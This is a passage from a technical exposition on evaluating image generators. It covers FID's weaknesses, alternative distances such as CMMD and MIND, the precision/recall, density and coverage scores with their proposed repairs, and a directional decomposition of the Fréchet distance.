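A distance computed on features reflects a difference only to the extent that the features encode it. If the network that computes them (the *feature extractor*) gives a street the same features with and without a cyclist, no formula applied to those features can reveal that one city has more cyclists. The user chooses the feature extractor, the reference set, the number of images and the software that prepares them. Any of these choices can change the score of the same generator, and sometimes the ranking of two generators.

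The Inception network discards some information before FID compares the datasets. Near its end, the network produces 2,048 maps, each an 8-by-8 grid recording how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the image. FID uses only the average of each map. A pattern with strength 6.4 at one position and 0 at the other 63 therefore has the same average, 0.1, as a pattern with strength 0.1 at all 64. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that this averaging makes the features less sensitive to local flaws.

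### What FID responds to in a photograph

The Inception features that FID compares are one layer away from the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues therefore suspected that FID largely measures how often those categories appear (*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, 2022). They tested this partly on human faces, for which ImageNet has no category.

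FID has no value for a single image, so the researchers computed the mean and covariance of 49,999 generated images and added one more. They then calculated how much a small change at each of 64 positions in that image would affect the FID, and drew the result as a heat map. For portraits generated to resemble FFHQ, a set of 70,000 faces from the photo site Flickr, the most sensitive regions usually lay outside the face, on whatever object the classifier had recognised, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a graduation cap. For cats, which have several ImageNet categories, the sensitive regions covered the animal better but also included washbasins in the background. As a check, the researchers added noise to either the more sensitive or the less sensitive half of each image, and FID rose more when the noise was in the more sensitive half.

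They then tried to lower FID by selecting from the generator's images without improving any of them. In the simpler experiment, they counted how many of 50,000 real images the classifier assigned to each category, and accepted generated images until each category held as many as its real counterpart. In the more thorough one, they generated 250,000 candidates, optimised a weight for each to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 images with probabilities proportional to the weights.

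| Images | FID, random selection | FID, categories matched | FID, weights optimised | Change in distance on CLIP features, weights optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 | −4.3% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 7.37 | 3.05 | −10.7% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 5.17 | 2.11 | −5.4% |
| Places | 12.96 | 11.76 | 3.59 | −11.1% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 9.39 | 5.92 | −4.9% |

Matching the categories lowered FID by 8 to 11%, and optimising the weights lowered it by 42 to 72%. Researchers would normally consider a 60% drop a major improvement, but the selected images looked no better. To confirm this, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recomputed the Fréchet distance with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions rather than to recognise ImageNet categories. That distance fell by at most about 2% when they matched the categories and by 4 to 11% when they optimised the weights. In another comparison,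 where image quality visibly differed, they found a difference of about 40% in the CLIP distance, which suggests that the smaller drops did not occur simply because CLIP features respond less to any improvement.

Changing the distance formula but keeping the Inception features did not help. The *kernel inception distance* (KID), which is the MMD on Inception features, uses a polynomial kernel that compares the first three moments. It fell by 87 to 96% under the optimised weights. A version with a Gaussian kernel, which can in principle detect any difference between two feature distributions, fell by nearly as much. The selected images did match the real ones more closely in Inception features, so a better distance between those features also fell.

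A generator can also gain this advantage by accident. Projected FastGAN uses a discriminator built on a network pretrained to classify ImageNet images. On faces, it reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2, an established GAN, though its faces were distorted much more often. StyleGAN2 scored better on the CLIP distance, in agreement with human viewers. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for spotting failed training and tracking one model during training. They think the risk lies in comparing models of different designs, and they recommend confirming any gain with a network not trained on ImageNet.

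### Measuring the sensitivity to single attributes

Heat maps show which parts of an image affect the distance, but not how much a given property changes it. Kabra and Balakrishnan (2024), in *F?D*, measured this with pairs of artificial faces. They generated 1,427 faces with light skin and short hair and without hats, glasses or make-up, then edited each one to change a single attribute, such as by adding a hat. From 1,000 pairs at a time, they built two sets in which the share of faces with the attribute differed by a known amount, from 0 to 100 percentage points. Because the two sets otherwise showed nearly the same faces, the Fréchet distance between them measured the effect of that attribute.

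In a second test, they blurred one region in real portraits, such as the eyes, and computed the distance from the originals. They ran both tests with six extractors:

| Extractor | What it learned from | Strong response | Weak response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | ImageNet categories | Hats | Wrinkles, face shape, frowning, blurred eyes |
| SwAV | ImageNet pictures without labels | Hats | Wrinkles, face shape, frowning, blurred eyes, nose and mouth |
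| SwAV-FFHQ | Portraits without labels | Skin tone | Hair length, blurred eyes, nose and mouth |
| FairFace | Labels for race, age and gender | Skin tone, hair length | Blurred eyes, nose and mouth |
| ArcFace | Recognising individual people | Skin tone, blurred eyes, nose and mouth | Hair length |
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | All attributes and regions tested | None found |

Kabra and Balakrishnan attribute these differences to what each network was trained to do. Hair length helps predict the gender labels in FairFace's training data, but a network that recognises individuals has to identify the same person after a haircut. Training an extractor on faces therefore does not necessarily make it suitable for evaluating them. Blurring every pair of eyes would barely raise a generator's FID, while producing too few hats would raise it considerably.

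The edits were imperfect because image generators tend to change related attributes together. Distances from different extractors also have different scales, so the results show only which attributes matter most within each extractor. But the approach would work for other subjects. For example, the developer with the two cities could add cyclists to a known share of street photographs and check that the distance changes before relying on it.

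### Replacing the Inception features

Two studies, from 2023 and 2024, compared FID with human judgement on a large scale and proposed replacements. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) tested 41 generators on four datasets. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers about whether an image was real or generated. The researchers considered a generator more realistic the more often people were wrong about its images.

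Diffusion models produced the most realistic images on three of the four datasets and tied with GANs on faces, yet GANs often had the better FID. No common score based on Inception features correlated strongly with human judgement except on CIFAR-10, the simplest dataset. FID penalises missing variety, which the participants could not see, so Stein and colleagues measured variety separately. They found that a loss of variety in the diffusion models did not explain the discrepancy. On ImageNet, for example, GigaGAN had a better FID than most diffusion models, although the variety of its images was further from that of the real data.

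The correlation returned when DINOv2, a network trained on a large set of unlabeled images, replaced Inception. With any one extractor, the Fréchet distance and the kernel distance ranked the generators almost identically, which suggests that the extractor mattered more than the formula. Because the participants judged only realism, agreement with them is little evidence of how well a score measures variety. One diffusion model with strong guidance still had a very good DINOv2 score, even though its images within each category were visibly alike.

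In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) compared Muse, a text-to-image model that refines each picture in several steps, with a version of it that stopped early. They used 1,633 prompts and three raters for each pair of images. The raters preferred the full model in 92.5% of cases and the shortened one in 6.9%, but the shortened model had the better (lower) FID, 18.42 against 21.40, and also the better KID.

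They also encoded each generated image as a grid of codes, replaced each code, with 20% probability, by a random one, and decoded the result. The images visibly deteriorated, but their FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. Heusel and colleagues had found that FID rises when blur or noise is added to the pixels, but this experiment shows that it does not rise with every kind of damage.

Jayasumana and colleagues proposed *CMMD*, the squared MMD between CLIP features, multiplied by 1,000 for readability. It uses the Gaussian kernel

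$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),\qquad \sigma=10 .$$

"Rethinking FID" changed the distance as well as the features because its statistical tests indicated that neither Inception nor CLIP features follow a Gaussian distribution. The resulting score, CMMD, rose from 0.721 to 1.190 for the damaged images. It was also lower, meaning better, for the full Muse model (0.721) than for the early-stopped version (0.951). For 30,000 images, the new distance took 0.07 seconds to compute, compared with 7 seconds for the Fréchet distance.

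A possible weakness of the MMD is its *bandwidth* $\sigma$, which sets how far apart two records can be and still count as similar. If it is tiny, each record resembles only itself, and if it is huge, all records resemble each other. The MMD approaches zero in both cases, as Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*. Jayasumana and colleagues found that the bandwidth hardly affected the overall trends in their data. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* warns that with many features, a poorly chosen bandwidth can greatly increase the number of images needed to detect a shift.

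*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) reports that, even for these newer scores, agreement with human judgement still depends strongly on the extractor. Versions of FID that use CLIP or DINO features also still average over positions, which hides local flaws. Training against any fixed extractor risks the Fréchet hacking described earlier, where image quality can get worse as the distance falls, according to *AdvFD*.

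Yang and colleagues therefore use several extractors. For each one, they divide the distance between generated images and the training set by the distance between real validation photographs and the training set. A ratio of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training set as the validation photographs are. With Inception features alone, their best FID gives a ratio of $0.72/1.68\approx 0.43$. Averaged over six extractors, the best ratio they report for their training method is 1.89, which is much more consistent with people still being able to tell the images from photographs.

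### Sample size and image processing

The sampling error that Chen measured between two sets of real images does not average to zero, so the score is *biased*, meaning wrong on average. The means of two samples of $n$ images from the same distribution differ slightly by chance, and squaring makes every difference positive. The first term of the formula therefore averages $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(C)/n$, where $\mathrm{Tr}(C)$ is the total variance of the features, and errors in the covariances add more.

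Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured how FID changes with sample size for StyleGAN2 faces. FID was 11.65 with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, 8.31 with 10,000 of each, and 5.30 with 50,000 of each. Repeated measurements at the same sample size varied by only about 0.05, so repeating the measurement with 5,000 of each would give nearly the same wrong value each time.

FID's bias depends on the generator, so using the same sample size for every model does not ensure a fair ranking. Jayasumana and colleagues note that changing the sample size can change which of two models ranks higher. FID∞ addresses this by computing FID at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite number of images. In the Muse comparison it still gave the worse model the better (lower) score, 17.19 against 20.16, because it corrects the sampling error but keeps the Inception features. KID and CMMD avoid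 the sample-size bias by leaving out the comparison of each image with itself, which makes their estimates correct on average at any sample size.

Bischoff and colleagues compared several distances on Inception features of ImageNet photographs and images from a diffusion model. FID clearly separated the two sets only with more than 2,000 images, whereas the other distances did so with fewer. Part of the reason is that fewer than 2,048 images are too few to determine the covariance of 2,048 features. In another test, FID was higher between two sets of photographs without dogs than between photographs of dogs and photographs of other subjects. The other distances were higher when one set showed dogs, as one would expect.

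Berthet and colleagues introduced the *Monge Inception Distance* (MIND) in May 2026 to reduce the number of images needed. MIND applies the sliced Wasserstein distance described earlier to Inception features and multiplies the result by three times the number of features, so that its values resemble FID's. During one training run on small ImageNet pictures, MIND computed on 5,000 images had a correlation of 0.997 with FID computed on 50,000. It separated generated from real images with 5,000 of each, while FID needed more than 10,000. MIND was also about 100 times faster to compute, because sorting numbers takes much less computation than taking the square root of a large matrix.

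These tests show that MIND can replace FID with less computation, but they don't show that it agrees better with human judgment. MIND normally uses the same Inception features as FID, and Berthet and colleagues state that they did not design it to judge aesthetics or legible text. An MMD also did about as well as MIND at ordering five stages of training correctly and at ranking levels of blur.

Slicing is less sensitive when two datasets differ in only a few features. If one of 2,048 features shifts by 1, a random direction captures on average 1/2,048 of the squared shift. The scaling factor brings the value back up to 3 but enlarges the sampling error by the same factor. Bischoff and colleagues shifted one feature in datasets with up to 1,000 features and found that the sliced distance was unreliable at detecting the change, while a classifier detected it consistently.

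Image processing can change the score even when the images and their number stay the same. Inception requires images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the software resizes them first. Many common libraries do this without enough smoothing, which creates false patterns along fine detail. Lee and Kim cite a finding that the resizing method alone can shift FID by several points. The copy of the network also affects the score. For the same StyleGAN2 generator, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues obtained 5.30 with the original TensorFlow version of Inception and 3.69 with the PyTorch version. Competing face generators often differ by less than 5 points, as Kabra and Balakrishnan note, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same procedure.

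### How the reference set changes the response

*Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (Lee and Pak, 2026) kept the generator fixed and varied the reference set. Lee and Pak ran Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open text-to-image model, with 15 to 50 denoising steps, because more steps generally give better images, and checked the quality with ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. As the images improved, FID fell when the reference set was either of two sets of portraits, but rose when it was ImageNet or either of two collections of everyday photographs, Flickr30K and COCO. The result for a reference set of images from the generator Midjourney was in between.

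To explain this, they described each reference set by two properties of its features. The *density* measures how closely the images lie together:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log d_{80}(x_i),$$

where $d_{80}(x_i)$ is the distance from image $x_i$ to its 80th nearest neighbour. The *effective rank* measures over how many directions the features spread, and equals $r$ if they spread equally over $r$ directions. The portraits were the densest sets and had the lowest effective ranks, 1,220 and 1,243, compared with 1,337 to 1,431 for the others. Density accounted for 71% of the variation between sets in how FID changed with additional steps, and effective rank for 66%. With DINOv2 features both figures were above 80%, so a newer extractor did not remove the dependence.

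A toy model shows how the reference set can have this influence. Suppose there are $D$ features, and the reference set varies in $r$ of them with variance 1 and not at all in the rest. The generator reproduces this distribution but adds independent noise with standard deviation $\lambda$ to every feature. In a feature the reference set does not use, the standard deviation rises from 0 to $\lambda$, which adds $\lambda^2$ to the distance. In a feature it does use, the standard deviation rises only from 1 to $\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$, which adds about $\lambda^4/4$. For small $\lambda$ the total is therefore

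$$W_2^2\approx (D-r)\,\lambda^2 .$$

With 2,048 features and $\lambda=0.1$, the distance is 8.3 if the reference set uses 1,220 directions and 6.2 if it uses 1,431. The same flaw therefore produces a smaller distance when the reference set is more varied.

The toy model explains why the strength of the response differs, but not why FID rises as images improve, because less noise always lowers the distance in the model. Lee and Pak acknowledge this and suggest that a realistic model would need noise that differs between directions. They also draw a possible explanation from separate measures of realism and variety. FID mostly followed realism against portraits, but followed variety more closely against ImageNet, Flickr30K and COCO, and variety can fall as individual images get better.

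The percentages are uncertain because they come from one generator and only six reference sets. Stable Diffusion may also be better at some subjects than others, which could explain part of the pattern. Lee and Pak recommend using concentrated reference sets such as FFHQ, or reporting the two properties alongside FID. But Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cut FID on FFHQ by two thirds without visibly improving the faces. A reference set that gives FID the right trend for one generator can still give misleading comparisons between generators. The developer with the two cities can't choose the reference set anyway, because it has to be the driving system's training data.

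### Better numbers that are still single numbers

Lee and Kim observe that researchers have usually responded to each problem with FID by replacing one scalar with another. DINOv2 and CLIP features made the score agree better with human judgments in the 2023 and 2024 studies. MIND takes less compute than FID and is harder to manipulate by matching means and covariances. But none of these scores identifies which property of the images differs.

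Comparing results from several extractors can hint at what changed. When FID falls by 66% and the CLIP distance by 4%, as with the selected faces, the improvement probably concerns ImageNet categories rather than the faces themselves. Averaging the results, as Yang and colleagues do, hides such differences between extractors. An average ratio of 1.89 could come from six ratios of 1.89, or from five ratios of 1 and one of 6.34. The second case would point to a fault that only one extractor detects.

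Bischoff and colleagues recommend using several kinds of distance, and their comparison of real and generated chest X-rays shows how much this can reveal. The sliced Wasserstein distance, the MMD and the Fréchet distance all placed the images from a GAN close to the real ones, while a classifier could easily tell the two sets apart. This disagreement suggested that the sets differed in a way some distances barely detected, but it didn't show what the difference was. When the researchers looked at the images, they noticed that the generated ones often had errors in the lettering at the top, where hospitals print details such as the patient's number and the date.

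## Separate scores for realism and variety

An image generator can fail by making unrealistic images or by leaving out part of what the real images show, and FID rises either way. The first widely used alternative to a single number scored these two faults separately. *Precision* is the share of generated images that fall where real images do, and *recall* is the share of real images that the generator could have produced.

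Suppose the real images show ten equally common kinds of object. A generator that makes five kinds perfectly and never makes the others has precision 1 and recall 0.5. A generator that covers all ten kinds evenly but produces junk half the time has precision 0.5 and recall 1. Both generators have a total variation distance of 0.5 from the real images, so this distance alone would not distinguish them.

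The developer with the two cities can use the same scores by treating the training data as the real images and the new city's photographs as the generated ones. Low precision then means many scenes in the new city resemble nothing in the training data. Low recall means many training scenes have no counterpart in the new city, which is usually less worrying.

### The curve between precision and recall

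Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, defined the two scores through the part that two distributions share. If $P$ is the distribution of real images and $Q$ that of generated ones, then $Q$ has precision $\alpha$ at recall $\beta$ if

$$P=\beta\mu+(1-\beta)\nu_P,\qquad Q=\alpha\mu+(1-\alpha)\nu_Q .$$

Here $\mu$ is the shared part, $\nu_P$ is what the generator misses, and $\nu_Q$ is what it makes but should not. For the generator that makes five kinds, $\mu$ is an even mixture of those five and accounts for half of the real images and all of the generated ones.

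Often several choices of $\mu$ are possible, and each gives a different pair of scores. Suppose a third generator makes all ten kinds perfectly but draws 99% of its images from five of them. If $\mu$ is the generator's own mixture, precision is 1 and recall is about 0.51. If $\mu$ is the even mixture of all ten kinds, recall is 1 but precision is only 0.02, because the rare kinds are fifty times too rare. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore plotted a curve of all the best pairs.

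Most researchers report only the two ends of the curve, the highest precision and the highest recall. For the third generator, both are 1. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, object that both can be 1 even for entirely different distributions, as long as each can produce everything the other can. They estimate the whole curve using classifiers that distinguish real images from generated ones. But their error bound grows exponentially with the number of features, so a reliable curve may require very many images.

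To compute the curve in practice, Sajjadi and colleagues grouped the Inception features of all real and generated images into 20 clusters and compared the fraction of each dataset that fell in each cluster. They first tested this on real CIFAR-10 photographs, comparing a reference set of five categories with sets of one to ten categories. The sets with four and six categories had similar FIDs, although the first lacked a category and the second had an extra one. Ideally, the first would have precision 1 and recall 0.8, and the second precision 0.83 and recall 1. The measured curves showed the expected loss of recall for the first set and of precision for the second.

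"Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall" compares two GANs trained on handwritten digits, both with an FID of 49. One made clear images of only some digits, and the other made poor images of all ten. The first had higher precision up to a recall of about 0.6, and the second had higher precision beyond that. This fits the results from a separate digit classifier, whose average confidence was 96.7% on the first GAN's images and 88.6% on the second's. The classifier's labels were also spread much more evenly across the digits for the second GAN.

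### Nearest neighbours in place of clusters

Three years before the study of ImageNet categories described earlier, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, replaced the clusters. They objected that a curve leaves open which of its points to use, and that the cluster method fails when many generated images are packed closely together. Their version gives one precision and one recall:

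1. Compute features for 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images with VGG-16, another image classifier.
2. Around each real image, draw a ball in feature space that just reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbour, with $k=3$. Together the balls approximate the region where real images lie.
3. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls.
4. Draw balls around the generated images in the same way. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one of them.

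They compared four versions of StyleGAN, a face generator. Version A used strong *truncation*, which restricts the generator's random input to typical values and makes the faces better but more alike. Version B had more variety and slightly lower quality. Version C had the best FID, although some of its faces were distorted, and nearly all of version D's faces were poor. B and D had almost the same FID, but D had much lower precision. The cluster method rated B, C and D as nearly perfect and gave the lowest precision to A, which had the best faces.

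FID can also be good when the generated images lack most of the variety in the real ones. BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, had a good FID but very low recall for lemons and broccoli. Photographs of lemons vary little, so leaving out much of that variation raises FID only slightly.

### Density and coverage

The balls can also hide differences between the datasets. Suppose brightness is the only feature and $k=2$. Four real photographs have brightness 1, 2, 3 and 10, and four generated ones have 2.5, 13, 15 and 17. The ball around the real photograph at 10 extends to its second-nearest real neighbour, at 2, so it covers 2 to 18 and contains every generated photograph. The ball around the generated photograph at 2.5 extends to its second-nearest generated neighbour, at 15, so it contains every real photograph. Precision and recall are both 1, although three of the four generated photographs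 are brighter than any real one.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, found such errors in larger datasets. When they added distorted faces to StyleGAN's output, about one for every ten normal ones, recall rose by more than 11%. They also compared two samples from the same Gaussian distribution with 64 features. Both scores should have been 1, but precision was 0.68 and recall was 0.67. In a third test, the data formed ten clusters and the generated points gradually moved into one of them. Recall did not reflect the loss of variety until that cluster held 90% of the points.

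"Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models" (Naeem et al., 2020) proposed *density* in place of precision and *coverage* in place of recall. Both measures use only the balls around real images, because generated images include more outliers than real ones.

| Score | Balls around | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Real images | Share of generated images inside at least one ball |
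| Recall | Generated images | Share of real images inside at least one ball |
| Density | Real images | Average number of balls that contain a generated image, divided by $k$ |
| Coverage | Real images | Share of real images whose ball contains a generated image |

With density, a generated image that lies only in the large ball of an outlier counts as $1/k$ instead of 1. When the two distributions are equal, expected coverage is about $1 - 1/2^k$ whatever the data look like, which is about 0.97 for $k=5$. Each of a real image's $k$ nearest neighbours is then equally likely to be real or generated, so the chance that all of them are real and the ball contains no generated image is about $1/2^k$.

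In the tests by Naeem and colleagues, the two samples from the same Gaussian had a density of 1.06 and a coverage of 0.97. The distorted faces raised coverage by less than 2%, and coverage fell steadily as the points moved into one cluster.

The new scores do not solve the brightness example, though. The three bright photographs count only 1/2 each, but the photograph at 2.5 lies in all four balls and counts 2, so density is still 0.875. That photograph alone also brings coverage to 1.

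### Failures on simple cases

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of realism and variety scores, including these two pairs, on artificial data for which they knew roughly what values a good score should give. Fourteen of their checks tested whether a score measures what it is supposed to. Precision and density each passed eight of these, recall and coverage each passed five, and the best of the twelve scores passed nine.

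None of the twelve scores detected a large difference in one feature when many other features were identical. Räisä and colleagues suspect that the identical features mask the difference because the scores rely on straight-line distance. This matters to the developer because a new city might differ from the old one mainly in one respect. The scores also didn't reliably distinguish whole numbers from decimals, which is important for tables of data.

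Density is about 1 for identical distributions, but it also reached about 200 for some pairs of clearly different distributions with many features. With 1,000 real points and $k=5$, 200 is the highest possible value, and it means that every generated point lies inside the ball of every real point. This can happen when the generated points sit near the centre of a cloud of real points that are all far from each other.

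Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of these scores can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. They accept that an imperfect score can still help compare generators, and that their artificial data are simpler than real data. But they argue that a score is unlikely to work on harder cases if it fails on simple ones.

Density has failed on real images too. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) compared 13 generators trained on CIFAR-10. RESFLOW had the highest density, 2.47. About 48,000 of the 50,000 real images had no RESFLOW image in their ball, while four had more than 10,000 each. These four were outliers, including an almost entirely grey ship and a cat on an object of the same colour.

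### Proposed repairs

Salvy and colleagues limited each ball to the median radius and each generated image's contribution to 1. In the brightness example, the ball around 10 now extends only from 8 to 12 and contains no generated photograph. The photograph at 2.5 counts as 1 and the others as 0, so the score is 0.25 before a final rescaling that sets the score of real images to 1. Under this measure, called *Clipped Density*, RESFLOW's score fell from 2.47 to 0.00. The four generators with the next-highest densities fell to 0.01 or less, so density had ranked the five worst generators highest.

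They also built *Clipped Coverage*, which counts how many generated images each ball contains, up to $k$. They calibrated both scores so that a set with 40% real images and 60% noise scores 0.4. The best CIFAR-10 generators scored about the same as this mixture, but that does not mean 60% of their images look like noise. On the 14 checks by Räisä and colleagues, Clipped Density passed nine and Clipped Coverage seven, a modest improvement, but both still missed the single differing feature.

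Coverage can be too high because one generated image may lie in the balls of many real ones. *GICDM* (2026) traces part of this to *hubs*, points that are near unusually many others when there are many features. *CADMA* (2026) corrects it by pairing images one to one, so a real image counts as covered only if it is paired with a generated image in its ball. In the brightness example, the generated photograph at 2.5 can be paired with only one of the three dark real photographs, and the one at 13 is paired with the real photograph at 10, so coverage falls from 1 to 0.5.

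The pairing also gives two other scores. One measures how many real images have a generated image nearby but no partner, which indicates kinds of image that the generator makes too rarely. The other measures how many generated images are left over near real ones, which indicates kinds it makes too often. In four tests with a known correct value between 0 and 1, the average error was 0.209 for ordinary coverage, 0.035 for Clipped Coverage and 0.027 for *CADMA*. Clipped Coverage was slightly more accurate than *CADMA* in one of the tests.

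Researchers still use the older scores. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026), for example, reports the 2019 versions of precision and recall for a new image generator. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) splits a Wasserstein distance into two parts, one for the realism of text and one for its variety. In that study, models trained on more varied artificial versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were more accurate. Like FID, precision and recall do not penalise a generator for copying its training images. *M3-Score* (2026) therefore measures memorisation separately when evaluating generated radiology images.

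### Which images are missing

A precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 show that a generator lacks variety, but not which kinds of image it leaves out. If it makes five of ten kinds, there are 252 possible sets of five, and all of them give the same two scores. Similarly, a precision of 0.5 doesn't show what is wrong with the unrealistic half of the generated images, which could be blurred, distorted or pure noise.

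Salvy and colleagues added photographs of trucks to the real images but not to the generated ones. Clipped Coverage fell while Clipped Density stayed the same. This correctly indicates that the generated images lack variety, but not that they lack trucks. A chest X-ray generator they also tested scored 0.06 for Clipped Density and 0.03 for Clipped Coverage. A hospital could conclude from these scores that the images are unsuitable, but an engineer would not learn what to fix.

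Scores based on balls offer a starting point because they are built from results for individual images. *CADMA* analyses 25,000 images in this way from StyleGAN-XL, a later version of StyleGAN, trained on CIFAR-10. The real images with no generated image nearby included old-style aircraft and roosters, and the images that the generator made too often included red cars. The method only selected the images, and people had to look at them to recognise what they had in common.

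## Splitting the Fréchet distance by direction in feature space

Precision and recall measure two faults that researchers chose in advance, so neither can show that one dataset is brighter or more crowded than the other. The *directional Fréchet distance*, which Lee and Kim introduced in October 2026, doesn't need a preset list of faults. It splits the FID into one part for each of a set of perpendicular directions in feature space, and the parts add up exactly to the FID. A direction is a fixed combination of features, such as "brighter" or "brighter and more crowded". If a few directions account for much of the distance, and someone can work out what they mean, the score partly describes how the datasets differ.

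### From one number to a matrix

The method needs only the means and covariances that FID already uses. Let $m_r$ and $C_r$ be the mean and covariance of the reference set's features, and $m_g$ and $C_g$ those of the generated images. For two Gaussians, the optimal transport map has a formula:

$$T(x)=m_g+S\,(x-m_r),\qquad S=C_r^{-1/2}\big(C_r^{1/2}\,C_g\,C_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}C_r^{-1/2}.$$

The map shifts the centre of the reference Gaussian to the centre of the other one, and stretches or squeezes the points around it. With a single feature, $S$ is the ratio of the two standard deviations. A point $x$ moves by $T(x)-x$, and FID is the average squared length of these moves. Lee and Kim collect the moves in a *displacement matrix*:

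$$M=\mathbb{E}\big[(T(x)-x)(T(x)-x)^{\top}\big]=(m_g-m_r)(m_g-m_r)^{\top}+(S-I)\,C_r\,(S-I),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term comes from the gap between the means and the second from the difference in spread. For a direction $w$ of length 1, the directional Fréchet distance is

$$\mathrm{FD}(w)=w^{\top}Mw=\mathbb{E}\big[(w^{\top}(T(x)-x))^2\big],$$

the average squared distance that points move along $w$.

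The parts add up to FID because of Pythagoras' theorem. If $w_1,\dots,w_D$ are perpendicular directions, one for each of the $D$ dimensions, the squared length of any move equals the sum of its squared lengths along these directions. Averaging over all points gives $\mathrm{FID} = \mathrm{FD}(w_1)+\dots+\mathrm{FD}(w_D)$.

The four street datasets from earlier are all at a Fréchet distance of 1 from the reference set, so they illustrate the information that the split recovers. The last two columns of the table compare the datasets along whichever feature accounts for the distance.

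| Dataset | Part along brightness | Part along crowding | Shift of the mean, in standard deviations | Variance relative to the reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (brighter) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B (more crowded) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C (less varied brightness) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D (more varied brightness) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |

The matrix $M$ distinguishes B from the other three, so the developer learns that the streets are more crowded. But A, C and D have the same $M$, because squaring the moves removes their sign and adds shifts and stretches together. The means and variances along the direction distinguish these three, and Lee and Kim report both for every direction they interpret.

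The parts also depend on which perpendicular directions one chooses. If mean brightness rises by 0.6 and mean crowding by 0.8, the parts along those features are 0.36 and 0.64. Along the direction that combines the two features in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8, the part is 1, and along the perpendicular direction it is 0, so a single direction describes the whole change. The *eigenvectors* of $M$ provide this second choice, since the first eigenvector is the direction with the largest possible part, the second has the largest part among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on.

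A feature can account for part of the distance even if its own mean and variance stay the same. In the earlier example of two features that become correlated at 0.8, the distance of 0.42 splits into 0.21 for brightness and 0.21 for pedestrians, although a developer who compared each feature separately would find no difference. Splitting the distance along the eigenvectors is clearer here too. The variance along "brighter with more pedestrians" rises from 1 to 1.8, which adds 0.12 to the distance, and the variance along "darker with more pedestrians" falls from 1 to 0.2, which adds 0.31.

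### Giving the directions names

An eigenvector in Inception feature space is a list of 2,048 weights on features that have no names. To interpret such lists, Lee and Kim compared 30,000 photographs from COCO with images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had generated from the same captions in 50 denoising steps. The FID was 14.6, of which the first eigenvector accounted for 24.0%, the second for 3.8% and the third for 2.5%.

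They named the directions with a dictionary of 24 photographic concepts:

1. Describe the two extremes of each concept in words, for example a single clean subject and a cluttered scene, and encode both descriptions with CLIP.
2. Rank the COCO photographs by how much closer they are to one description than to the other, and keep the top and bottom 10%.
3. Subtract the mean Inception features of the bottom group from those of the top group. The result is the concept's direction in Inception space.
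4. Approximate the eigenvector by a weighted sum of concept directions, using a regression method (the Lasso) that sets most weights to zero.

The *cosine* between the eigenvector and its approximation measures the fit. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the first eigenvector it was 0.74. Simplicity of composition had the largest weight, 0.55, followed by depth of field at 0.12. The generated images were shifted along this direction by 0.69 standard deviations, towards simple pictures of single subjects.

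The second eigenvector matched a mixture of brightness, weather, crowd density and indoor or outdoor setting, with a cosine of only 0.49. The two sets had the same mean along it, but the generated images had 0.56 times the variance, so they covered a narrower range of these conditions. The CLIP concepts matched the third eigenvector with a cosine of only 0.17, so Lee and Kim tried a second dictionary, the weights Inception uses to score ImageNet categories. This matched the eigenvector to a group of foods, including Dungeness crab, mashed potato and burrito, with a cosine of 0.40. The generated images varied slightly more than the COCO images along this eigenvector.

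In these fits, a cosine of 0.74 means that the named combination covers only about 55% of the eigenvector's squared length, and a cosine of 0.49 means only about 24%. Lee and Kim also measured the direction for simple composition without fitting anything to $M$. It accounted for 10.9% of FID, less than half of the 24.0% for the eigenvector they named after it. The 10.9% is the safer estimate of how much of the distance concerns composition.

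The first eigenvector also pointed in almost the same direction as the line joining the two means, with a cosine of 0.99, so subtracting one mean from the other would have found nearly the same direction. The gap between the means makes up only about a fifth of this FID, though, and the rest comes from differences in covariance spread over many directions.

Lee and Kim checked the result by repeating the analysis with DINOv2 features. The first eigenvector again concerned simplicity of composition, and the generated images were again simpler than COCO, by 2.2 standard deviations. This eigenvector accounted for 14.0% of the distance, and the cosine was 0.41. The agreement makes it less likely that the finding is specific to Inception features, although the looser fit makes the name "simplicity of composition" less certain.

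### Why better images raised FID on COCO

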